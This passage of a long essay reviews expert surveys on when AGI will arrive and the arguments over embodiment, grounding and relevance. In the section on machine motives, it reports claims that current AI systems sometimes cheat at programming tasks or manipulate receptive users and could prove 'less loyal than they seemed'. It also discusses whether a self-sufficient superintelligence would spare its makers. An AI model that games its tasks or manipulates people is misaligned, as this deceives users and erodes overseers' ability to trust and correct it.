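Grace and colleagues had a far larger sample and asked mostly about dates. In October 2023 they invited everyone who had published the year before in six leading venues for AI research, about 20,000 people according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later served on the panel behind the AAAI report, declined, objecting that many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear an AI catastrophe. If others declined for the same reason, the sample overrepresents people who take that fear seriously, although the organisers' own checks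 found similar response rates across most groups.

Nonresponse is a problem for all such surveys, and it is often worse in others than in the one by AI Impacts. Its *FAQ*, which defends the method, compares the survey's 15% response rate with the 4% rate of a rival survey that had 53% more participants.

The organisers gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the form short. They received 1,714 answers about when machines could do every task (HLMI) and 774 about when they could do every occupation. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The "50% date" is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, so it does not mean that half the respondents expected the event by then.

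| | 50% date in 2016 survey | In 2022 | In 2023 | 10% date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2027 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2037 |

In all three surveys, the forecast date for automating every occupation was more than 60 years later than the date for automating every task. This is very odd, because occupations are made up of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so a consistent respondent should not give occupations a later date.

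Both definitions include physical work, so both dates should already allow time for robots to catch up with software, and this lag probably does not explain the gap between them. Respondents also did not regard physical tasks as uniquely hard. They gave folding laundry at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues' chart of the most distant milestones shows wiring a house beside writing a machine learning paper and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

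Sarma and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", which ruled this out. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, because people find it hard to picture a world where every job could be automated but most have not been.

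One difference Grace and colleagues point to is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars and collapses, which would make their dates later. But disruption should have little effect on the near future, and even the 10% dates are ten years apart. Counting from 2023, the 10% date is 4 years away for tasks and 14 for occupations, and the 50% date is 24 years away for tasks and 93 for occupations. At both points, the wait for occupations is between three and four times as long as the wait for tasks. Neither a fixed delay for robotics nor a risk of disruption that builds up slowly would produce that pattern.

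The other difference, in what people were asked first, is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a late date for "all occupations". The people asked about "every task" didn't answer these questions first, and may have imagined a typical task. Putting the job questions before the task question for half the sample would test this explanation.

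A third set of answers is closer to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level during their time in it. When Grace and colleagues projected this progress forward at a constant rate, the median area reached human level in 19 years. This somewhat supports the 2040s over the 2110s, but it is weak evidence about the slowest areas, which determine when machines can do everything. The 69-year gap is best ignored in the dispute over embodiment.

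### Surprising systems

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely state-of-the-art AI systems in 2043 were to have various traits, a topic few surveys had covered with fixed answers. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that the systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that they would frequently behave in ways that surprise people. About 81% expected them to talk like a human expert on most topics.

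This is the best survey evidence that researchers expect advanced AI to be hard to predict. It is weaker evidence that they expect it to be alien, because a brilliant colleague also finds unexpected ways to achieve goals. The answers on conversation suggest that many respondents pictured an AI that would seem human on the surface but still surprise people.

On another question, only 20% of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028, five years ahead, would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning a correct and understandable account of how it had decided. This question is closer to the claim about non-human-like intelligence because it concerns inner workings. However, people are also often wrong about the causes of their own decisions, and the survey had no matching question about humans. A respondent could have answered "unlikely" because neural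 networks work strangely, or just because they are large and nobody has finished explaining them yet.

The respondents thought superintelligence would probably follow HLMI, but that it might take decades. They gave a median 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, rising to 60% within thirty years. They also rated the argument that AI could speed up its own development enough to make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "even chance", as it had been in 2016 and 2022.

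### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Impacts figures are still widely used, and Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, call the 2023 round the most recent large expert survey. More recent opinions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since the summer of 2025. Every month, LEAP puts new questions to AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. It also includes "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, and a sample of the public for comparison. Because many of the same people answer each time, the organisers can tell whether people have changed their minds or the sample has changed, which was not possible with the earlier surveys.

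In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel considered AGI in the non-physical sense described earlier, and the organisers treated robotics in a separate wave. The definition sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in the institute's article puts it at "top human performance". The difference is large in fields like mathematics or law, where the best person is far ahead of someone at the 90th percentile.

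The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Readers could easily take 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI has an even chance. It isn't, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

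- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The probability therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057 if it rises steadily over that period. This is approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people.

The LEAP date is about ten years later than 2047, the AI Impacts date for every task. Yet LEAP's target looks easier, because it leaves out physical work and sets a looser cost limit, and its panel answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. The date may be later partly because LEAP's system must be on sale and must convince a majority of a panel, whereas AI Impacts asked only about feasibility. The LEAP panel also includes economists and policy researchers. Wording matters too, since the two ways of asking for a date in the AI Impacts survey gave answers 17 years apart. Because the two surveys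 asked different people different questions, the ten-year difference doesn't show whether experts think bodies will slow AI down.

Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both in 2025 and nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are modest, and 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. In the later wave, the experts gave an average probability of 35% to level 9 or above by 2040, while their answers imply a probability of about 20% for AGI by 2039. So some experts apparently expect AI to transform society before it can do every desk job superbly, or at least before a majority of the panel agrees that it can.

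### The 2030 scenarios

An earlier LEAP question led to a dispute about whether the organisers had measured probabilities. The organisers described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The moderate scenario falls between the two. According to the published summary, experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

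The question asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. A critic objected that the summary had presented a forecast of other people's opinions as a forecast about AI.

The objection is correct, and the difference can be large. Two panellists could both answer 23% for the rapid scenario while holding different views of its probability. The first thinks there is a 20% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel would choose "rapid", and an 80% chance of slower progress, in which case 6% still would. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 6% = 22.8%, or about 23%. The second is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of the panel will be impressed enough to call it rapid. The published figure doesn't show that the first gives the rapid scenario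 a 20% chance and the second gives it none. A predicted share equals a probability only if the whole panel would agree on which scenario had occurred, whatever the outcome.

Asking in this way has a decent rationale, because nobody can directly measure whether progress has been "rapid", but the organisers can count votes in 2030 and score the forecasts. They could have kept this advantage by asking instead for the probability that "rapid" would get the most votes. The Wave 8 question on AGI does roughly this. It asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so its answers are real probabilities. They still depend on the panel's willingness to apply the label, which could lag behind the technology by years if people keep raising their standards.

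Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on Artificial General Intelligence* reports a canvass of experts from autumn 2023. In it, 45% thought it somewhat or very likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had arrived, and 49% thought it unlikely. These figures are shares of experts, but readers can mistake them for the probability that the experts gave. If everyone in the first group had meant a 60% chance and everyone in the second had meant 10%, the average across both groups would have been about 34%. If the second group had meant 40%, the average would have been about 50%.

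LEAP's near-term questions are more concrete, and the first results are already available. In Wave 8, panellists forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The expert median was 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, AI had made most of the progress the experts expected for the year, though on software tasks, which do not require hands.

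## Written comments from the experts surveyed

Müller and Bostrom's respondents could also write comments, which gave them room to explain their expectations as dates and ticked boxes did not. PT-AI published about 70 of these comments. Some commenters described a route to HLMI step by step, and others explained why they thought there wasn't one. Interviewers and survey organisers have collected similar material since, most recently in early 2026.

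A comment is good evidence that someone in the field holds a view, and of their reasons for it, but poor evidence of how many others agree. Whole brain emulation got 49 ticks, but nobody argued in the comments that it is the best route. The closest was an unnamed respondent who thought HLMI could come either from "reverse engineering" the human brain or from invention, and wanted researchers to try both. Robotics got only seven ticks, yet at least four people wrote about what robots would contribute. Anyone who judged support from the comments would rank robotics above emulation. People tend to write when they have a theory to promote or a complaint about the questions. PT-AI also published the comments without showing which boxes each person had ticked, so readers can't match reasons to votes.

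### Learning from brains and animals

Yamakawa thought emulation would first need several breakthroughs in measuring the brain. He proposed instead to work out what each region computes and then program it. By his count, researchers had already found the basic algorithm for more than half the regions involved in high-level cognition and control. He gave the basal ganglia and the cerebellum as examples, and explained the cerebellum by feed-forward control, in which a controller acts on a prediction instead of waiting to correct an error.

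The main brain regions left to explain were the neocortex and the hippocampus. Yamakawa linked the brain's unexplained functions to two old difficulties in AI, grounding and the frame problem, which is how a reasoner can tell what an action leaves unchanged without checking everything it knows. He expected researchers to find the missing principles between 2015 and 2019, and HLMI to follow between 2017 and 2025.

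Those dates have passed, and neuroscientists still don't agree on what the neocortex computes. The weak step was probably counting regions, because that treats the neocortex as just one of many, although it makes up most of the human brain and does much of what people mean by thinking. "More than half" was also a generous estimate, because an algorithm that reproduces what a region does may differ from the one the region uses.

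The roboticist Fabio Bonsignorio argued that robotics had hit a bottleneck because harder tasks made systems exponentially more complex, which left them less robust and adaptable. He proposed reverse-engineering animal intelligence with help from neuroscience, artificial life and synthetic biology. HLMI would then arrive "incidentally" from the development of animal-like robots.

Jean-Daniel Dessimoz gave robots a more modest role. He valued them as testbeds for turning theories into experiments and as a way to put artificial cognition to wide use. Someone who agreed with him could consider robots very important and still not select "robotics" from a list of approaches that might contribute most.

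In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the economist Robin Hanson expected computers as capable as the brain within about a century if brain emulation succeeds, and in two to four centuries if it doesn't. Müller and Bostrom had looked for a link between approaches and dates and found none, but averaging a group's answers can hide a link that an individual respondent makes.

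### Combining methods, and merging with machines

Weinbaum thought no single approach would be enough. He saw complex adaptive systems, in which many interacting parts adjust to one another, as the missing approach and wanted more work on them. He also wanted researchers to build systems that identify problems, because narrow AI was already better at solving them.

Another respondent favoured "an overlay of techniques, encompassing logic, swarms AND evolution", but left "integrated cognitive architectures" blank because the phrase seemed to mean something else. So the 42% who ticked that box don't include everyone who wanted to combine methods. Ben Goertzel, one of the organisers of the AGI-09 survey, still favoured a combination in 2018, when he said at a conference in Prague that researchers already had the core algorithms and needed to connect them differently, and that human-level AI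 was less than ten years away. Robitzski's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* also reports a light-hearted final round in which Goertzel predicted it would arrive on 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday.

Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, made the comment closest to the idea of scaling. He attributed the field's acceleration to the combination of large datasets, growing distributed computing power, better sensors and AI techniques. He was describing recent progress, and didn't say that further progress of this kind would lead to HLMI.

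Others have repeated Weinbaum's other suggestion, that people and machines would converge, but its supporters make different claims. Weinbaum offered it as a path to superhuman intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told IEEE Spectrum that merging with AI was the best way to keep it safe. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Ultimate Team-Up*, the futurist John Smart describes a "symbiotic fusion" that is already happening and continues billions of years of natural development. Someone could accept Weinbaum's forecast but reject Kurzweil's claim about safety, for instance because a person with a brain implant might be no safer than a machine.

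Convergence also makes HLMI harder to define. Richard Sutton complained that the 2012 questions seemed to assume people working without technological help. If a lawyer with an AI assistant counts as a human lawyer, the standard rises whenever the assistant improves, and machines alone might never reach it.

Smart's essay comes from a canvassing, in which organisers invite many people to write in without trying to draw a random sample. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts between December 2025 and February 2026 and received 386 responses, 251 of which included written answers. They asked how people would cope with AI, so routes to AGI come up only in passing. The analyst Ray Wang, for example, expected "Physical AI" in robots and vehicles to draw on cameras and other sensors as well as the online data that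 language models use. This resembles the argument about grounding, but Wang didn't say that AGI would require grounding.

Language models now also complicate the use of written comments as evidence. Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about using them, 19% said they had used one somewhat and 7% said it had made a significant difference to their response. Some of the reasons given may therefore have come from a language model, even if the writers agreed with them.

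### People who doubted the goal

Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, objected that most of the questionnaire made sense only to people who believed HLMI was possible. He wanted separate options for doubting that anyone would achieve it and for being convinced that nobody would. The form offered only "No method will ever contribute to this aim".

That may help explain why far more people ticked this box than answered "never" when asked for a date. Doubters who weren't certain had no milder box to tick, and could then have given a distant year. Ziemke also disliked having to assume that HLMI would exist when answering the questions about its consequences, because this made doubters' answers hard to interpret.

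Mark Bishop gave one of the fullest arguments for "never". He accepted that machines might equal or exceed people in particular professions, but did not think these separate abilities would combine into a general one. Combining them would require an overall understanding that he could not imagine any algorithm producing. An anonymous respondent took almost the opposite view, that separate narrow programs for medical diagnosis, legal work and so on might together meet the definition of HLMI without being generally intelligent.

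Neither thought a bundle of programs would have general intelligence, but they disagreed about whether professions need it. A profession such as law includes unexpected situations that combine several kinds of knowledge, which supports Bishop. But the definition required only typical human performance in most professions, and a typical practitioner may spend most of the day on routine cases.

C. D. Spyropoulos doubted only digital machines. He thought they would take over specific tasks, such as recognising faces, but would never combine as many different abilities as a person does. He thought biological computers might do so, and the prospect frightened him. He could reasonably have ticked "No method" with digital machines in mind, even though he did not rule out all machines.

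Benjamin Kuipers, who works on AI and robotics, worried about obstacles that nobody had thought of. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert's hope of mechanising mathematics looked plausible, but by 1935 Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Kuipers used this theorem as an example of how understanding a problem better can reveal an unexpected barrier, though he didn't think it prevented AI. The possibility of such barriers is a good reason to be less confident of any predicted date for AGI, but it doesn't favour one route over another.

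Another respondent wrote that AI would go "nowhere worthy" until researchers took account of Dreyfus's objections. Dreyfus had argued for decades that human understanding depends on bodily skills and a background familiarity with the world that nobody can write down as rules. The same idea leads some people to recommend embodied AI. A reader of Dreyfus could conclude either that machines need bodies or that the whole project will fail, and the comment is too short to show which the respondent believed.

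### Different experience, different abilities

Pei Wang's view that machines will not think like people follows from his definition of intelligence. He defined it by the general principles, such as adaptation, that govern how a system solves problems, rather than by which problems it can solve. A machine and a person could follow the same principles but develop different skills because their experiences differ. Wang therefore denied that an AGI would necessarily match people in most professions, so a machine he would call an AGI could fail to meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI.

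The more an AI's experience differs from a human's, the more its behaviour should differ too. A robot that learns to navigate a warehouse by sonar shares little experience with a child at school. A program that learns from billions of pages of human writing gets much of its experience second-hand from people, so by Wang's reasoning it should behave more like them than the robot does.

Participants at AGI-09 estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, and when it would do science worthy of a Nobel Prize. One participant argued that the Nobel Prize might be easier because a machine taking the Turing test would have to hide its mental superiority. Another said that the Turing test required the same kinds of intelligence as Nobel-level science, plus the ability to "fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies", such as irrationality and emotion. One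 also pointed out that people get bored, let their minds wander and think about sex, none of which helps with research. Goertzel and colleagues added that nobody had a compelling reason to pay for a machine that could imitate such traits.

The group's median forecasts suggest a different order from these remarks, which are the most memorable in the survey. Müller and Bostrom report a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 and of Nobel-level work by 2045. The remarks are also based on the assumption that engineers would have to add human quirks on purpose, but a program trained to imitate human writing learns them along with everything else.

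### What a machine would want

Claudius Gros complained that the questionnaire covered how well such machines would process information but not what would motivate them. He thought nobody could yet predict what they would do. He rejected the common assumptions that intelligence and logic are enough for a machine to set its own goals and that an advanced machine will simply carry out its operator's orders.

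Van der Zant, who founded the household-robot competition RoboCup@Home, thought a machine's "phylogeny", the line of earlier systems from which it descends, allowed a rough prediction of how it would behave. He trusted the descendants of household robots more than those of military systems, even once the machines were more capable than people.

The argument is that developers keep the designs that suit their customers, so customers' needs shape the machines. Others have since made the same argument without the warning about armies. Martine Rothblatt, a transhumanist entrepreneur, told IEEE Spectrum that computers would be overwhelmingly friendly because there is no market for a bad robot. Smart thinks people are domesticating AI as they once domesticated animals, by retiring systems that don't cooperate well enough. He denies that AI is an "alien intelligence".

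This selection can only act on what people notice, so a machine that merely appears helpful will sell until someone can tell it from one that is. In the 2026 canvassing, Nisan Stiennon, formerly of OpenAI, writes that today's systems try to obey people most of the time but sometimes cheat at programming tasks or manipulate receptive users (Stiennon, 2026). Stiennon fears that AIs running farms, factories and armies could prove "less loyal than they seemed". Van der Zant's contrast between household and military robots is also weaker if a company sells the same general-purpose model to both households and militaries.

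Thomsen based his reassurance on the machine's own interests rather than its makers' choices. He compared the risk to that of nuclear weapons. For decades, people have been able to wipe out human culture and have avoided it, partly because an atomic war would harm the winner too. He expected a superintelligent agent to reason similarly about destroying its makers.

The comparison works only while the machine depends on people. Today AI systems need people to supply electricity, make chips and repair equipment, but a machine with enough capable robots could do these things itself. Prudence helps an agent pursue its goals but doesn't determine what they are. Once a machine could manage alone, its rationality would lead it to protect people only if its goals required their survival. Thomsen's argument therefore can't reassure anyone about the long run until he answers Gros's question about motives.

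Thomas Dietterich doubted that the problem would arise, because he saw no incentive to build machines with broad powers to act. He expected systems to advise people using all the world's information but to have very limited permission to act. He thought the main danger would then be machines that acted by manipulating people, which would require several machines with different owners to collude. This forecast has not held up well. Stiennon reports that users increasingly give AI systems access to their computers and the internet.

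The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made the kind of prediction that Gros thought impossible. He told IEEE Spectrum that machines with their own goals would mostly lose interest in life on Earth once they understood it, and would head for space, where there are more resources. He did not explain why machines that choose their own goals would choose to pursue resources in space.

Other people think the future is unpredictable for reasons unrelated to motives. The roboticist Rodney Brooks put human-level machines well over 100 years away and saw no point in worrying about a world so different from ours. Field (2026), writing for the canvassing, compares the arrival of superior machines to a black hole's event horizon, beyond which nobody can see. Brooks's difficulty in predicting the future should shrink as the date approaches, and research on motivation might reduce Gros's. If Field is right,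 people may have to wait until the machines exist to learn what happens next.

### From monkey brains to computer code

Sandberg and Bostrom asked survey respondents in 2011 what milestone would convince them that human-level machine intelligence was at most five years away. They print 24 answers. Ten name an animal-level mind or a brain emulation, and the animals include a mouse, a rat, a dog, a crow, a monkey and a chimpanzee. Three name a child's level of intelligence, and nine name something else. The other two respondents said they had no milestone or not enough confidence in one.

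Ten of 24 respondents listed a milestone related to animals or emulation, a larger share than the 8 of 32 who had chosen emulation as the most likely form of the first human-level machine. The ten did not necessarily favor copying brains, because someone who expected a completely artificial design could still believe that a working monkey emulation would leave only the problem of size. Five of them also listed a milestone unrelated to animals or emulation, such as passing the Turing test or producing AI mathematicians as good as the best humans.

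Brooks thought machines might be as intelligent and conscious as dogs in 50 to 100 years, but that human-level machines could take many hundreds of years. He would not have accepted dog-level machines as a sign that human-level ones were five years away. His estimates also covered consciousness, which the 2011 form didn't mention.

Newer interviews contain very different milestones. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of AI research, and finally runs whole research projects. Their milestones included 10,000 lines of correct code, an AI that trains another model without help, and a new training method that works on a large model. None of the milestones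 listed in the appendix involves an animal's mind, a brain emulation or a robot.

Much of this difference comes from the questions. The interviewers asked about AI that speeds up AI research, and recruited some participants by searching for papers on that subject. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and only one author identified the themes in the transcripts. Four of the 24 answers in 2011 had already mentioned AI that did mathematics, computer science or AI research. The interviews therefore don't show that experts as a whole had shifted their focus from animals to programmers.

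The newer milestones are easier to check than the emulation of a dog, for which nobody could calculate a similar date. One participant proposed watching for AI that can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. The participant thought this would take about five more doublings in task length at roughly four months each, or 20 months, which points to spring 2027.

Participants disagreed about whether the path was clear. Those at leading AI companies mostly thought it was, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies see the newest systems first, but they also have a financial interest in believing the path is clear. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. A doctoral student said that even experts can't reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance,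 which makes it hard to train a machine to produce one.

One company researcher suggested three milestones for how alien AI systems become. First, people can't understand how a model works at all. Second, the model no longer reasons in readable steps. Third, it achieves things that it couldn't explain to people, just as a ten-year-old couldn't follow an explanation of how today's language models work. Field and colleagues present these as signs of accelerating progress, but the milestones also describe how a machine could become less human-like without anyone intending it. Wang expected machines to differ from people because of their experience, whereas here the difference comes from ability, so it could appear even in a machine trained only on human writing.

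## Theoretical arguments for and against each expectation

Most of the experts who commented on the surveys gave a conclusion and one or two reasons for it. Philosophers and engineers had already worked out fuller versions of these arguments, many of them during a dispute in the 1980s and early 1990s over whether a program that only manipulates symbols could be intelligent.

### Robots before reasoning

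The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the best-known case for starting with bodies. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, argued partly from the history of life:

1. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that move around and react to their surroundings than it then took to produce language and reasoning.
2. The time evolution took over an ability indicates how hard that ability is to build.
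3. So moving and reacting are the hard part of intelligence, and engineers should build them first.

Brooks dated the first cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first insects to 450 million and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. By those dates, 87% of the history of life passed before insects appeared, and humans have existed for the last 0.07%.

Most mobile robots of the time built an internal map, planned a route on it and then moved. Brooks designed robots without a map. He argued that a robot can use the world as its own model because it can always look again. Each robot had several layers of control, all connected directly to its sensors and motors. One layer kept it from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. These robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

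Hans Moravec, another roboticist, used the same evolutionary reasoning in 1988 to explain what people now call Moravec's paradox. Engineers can fairly easily give a computer an adult's skill at draughts or intelligence tests, but not a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving. He argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is so recent that people are still bad at it. Michie had noticed the same contrast in 1973.

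The argument's weak step is inferring how hard an ability is to build from how long it took to evolve. Evolution wasn't working towards reasoning, which may have appeared late only because it seldom helped animals to breed. Similarly, no large animal has evolved wheels, though wheels are easy to make. Even if movement is harder to build than reasoning, it doesn't follow that a machine must have it first. Moravec's paradox suggests the opposite order, with programs doing office work long before robots can do housework. The paradox is a good reason to expect physical jobs to be automated late, but it gives little support to the claim that AGI in the non-physical sense needs a body.

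A machine can also do only so much by looking at the world again. *Brooks*, a set of lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, objects that memory, reasoning and learning from what others say all require concepts, and therefore representations. A robot can't learn what happened yesterday, or what a city it has never visited is like, by looking again at its surroundings. The notes add that Brooks may have meant only the "bulkiest parts" of intelligence, which would leave representation a role in language and problem solving. On that reading, his robots are a start on general intelligence, but most of what the surveys asked about has yet to be achieved.

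In *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (1993) agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but not that this required robots. He argued that an operating system or a database is a real environment too, because nobody simplified it for the agent and the agent's actions there have consequences. Experiments in software are also cheaper, and researchers don't have to spend years getting wheels and cameras to work.

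Etzioni's group built such an agent, the "softbot" described in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994). Its effectors, the parts it acts with, included email and commands for moving files, and its sensors were internet search facilities such as Archie and Gopher. Much of Brooks's argument still holds, because the softbot removes only the need for a physical body and still perceives, acts and deals with surprises.

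### Words defined only by other words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the grounding problem, asked readers of *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more unknown words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as scholars have deciphered dead languages, by using what they know about the world and what people write about. Someone with no first language would keep looking up words without ever learning what any of them meant. Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in that position.

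To solve this, Harnad proposed tying some of the words to the senses. The machine would learn which features of its sensory input distinguish horses from everything else, and attach the name "horse" to that category. It could then learn further words from descriptions. If it can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn what a zebra is from one sentence.

Harnad's 1990 argument was aimed at rule-based AI, and he proposed neural networks as the part that would learn the categories. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in a thought experiment called the octopus test, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. When a bear attacks one of them and that person asks how to make a weapon out of sticks,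 the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, reduces this family of arguments to three lines:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Nothing can really think without senses.
3. So language models don't really think.

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the claim that thinking requires senses. The claim covers every possible thinker, so a single exception would refute it. Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything but proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This seems coherent, and he finds no convincing evidence that every thought has a sensory ingredient. Such a being could also think about itself, causes and logic, but it could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", and perhaps not "walking" or ordinary space. Chalmers admits that his case is quick and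 far from conclusive.

A language model is better off than a pure thinker because it receives text. Chalmers argues that a being with only text could think about Barack Obama, since people who met Obama wrote about him and others repeated the name, forming a chain of use that leads back to him. Most people who can think about Obama are connected to him in a similar way. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach a related conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, including reference (the link between a representation and what it stands for) and the link between words and sensorimotor experience. They consider reference the important kind here, and argue that training on people's judgements of a model's answers can help establish it. In their view, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

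Others think this credits the machine with meaning that comes from people. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because people have already given the text its meaning and a model can only pass that meaning on or lose some of it by making things up. Harnad still holds a similar view. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he admits that what ChatGPT can do surprises him, but he denies that it understands and calls verbal grounding parasitic on sensorimotor grounding.

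This disagreement matters less for AGI forecasts than it first appears, because the survey definitions concern what a machine can do. A program that does an accountant's job still does it if the meaning of its symbols comes only from people. The grounding argument bears on AGI only when combined with the premise that an ungrounded system will fail at some task. Bender and Koller added that premise, predicting that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Their argument is therefore testable, which makes it more useful to a forecaster than an argument about understanding alone.

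*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites mathematical work by William Merrill and colleagues on how much a learner can get from text alone. Their learner sees only which statements speakers assert. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent, and so behave as if it knew their meanings. If values can change with context, as they do for English words such as "here" and "she", there are languages for which no program can do this. But this negative result concerns exact success in the worst case, and work such as accounting requires much less than that.

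Practical versions of the argument have held up less well. In *Post-Embodied AI*, Ben Goertzel pointed out in 2004 that the Cyc database listed 14 logical senses of "in" and still seemed to miss the essential one, which people learn from thousands of examples of things inside other things. Goertzel thought general text could not easily fill the gap, because a program needs common sense to understand the text and needs the text to acquire common sense. Language models overcame this circular problem by gradually learning both from an enormous amount of text. The essay's more cautious claim, that experience of a body makes a machine much easier to teach, does not depend on the circular problem.

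Adding sensors to a model could address remaining concerns about grounding. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, notes that engineers already train models on images as well as text, and train others to control bodies, and suggests doing more of this in virtual worlds. Arguments based on perception support giving a model a camera at least as strongly as they support giving it a body that can move. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, tested whether connections between words and scenes form inside such models and concluded, with qualifications, that they do.

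### Knowing what matters

Hubert Dreyfus's argument began with relevance. Suppose a program has a list of facts about birthday parties. To choose a present it has to know which of these facts apply to this child and this party. A programmer can add rules about when each fact applies, but then the program needs more rules about when to use those rules, and so on without end. People escape the regress, according to Dreyfus, because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime's familiarity with human situations, so that what matters simply stands out. The argument then runs:

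1. Intelligent behaviour in open-ended situations depends on this background.
2. Nobody can write the background down as facts and rules that apply regardless of context.
3. A digital computer can use only what someone has written down in that way.
4. So no digital computer will behave intelligently in open-ended situations.

In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus challenged optimists to show how a machine could either ignore the human context or have it programmed in. A machine could also learn it. Nobody wrote down this context for a neural network trained on a large share of the world's writing, but much of it is implicit in how people tell stories, give advice and complain about presents. The claim that a computer can use only explicit, context-free facts was reasonable in 1972, when Dreyfus published the book that made him famous, but it is false of such a network. Dreyfus's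 later choice of target reflects this, since his lecture on the commonsense knowledge problem, *Why Symbolic AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 1998), was about one approach to AI.

This reply does not address Dreyfus's claim about the body. Descartes thought that no machine could respond sensibly to every new situation, and that people can because they have immaterial souls. Dreyfus suspected that machines fall short because they lack bodies, since being in a situation at all might depend on being able to act on it. He offered this as a conjecture about what produces flexible behaviour. Chalmers doubts that lacking a body leaves a large gap. A model trained only on text doesn't know how to ride a bicycle, but researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt such models to control a body, which suggests that the text had already supplied much of the background.

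### Learning causes by acting

The argument about causes has the clearest mathematics. A machine watching two lamps, A and B, might see both on 40% of the time, both off 40%, only A on 10% and only B on 10%. A might control B through a slightly unreliable wire, or B might control A. Either arrangement would produce exactly these percentages.

| What is really happening | Chance that B is on when A happens to be on | Chance that B is on when someone switches A on by hand |
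|---|---|---|
| A controls B | 80% | 80% |
| B controls A | 80% | 50% |

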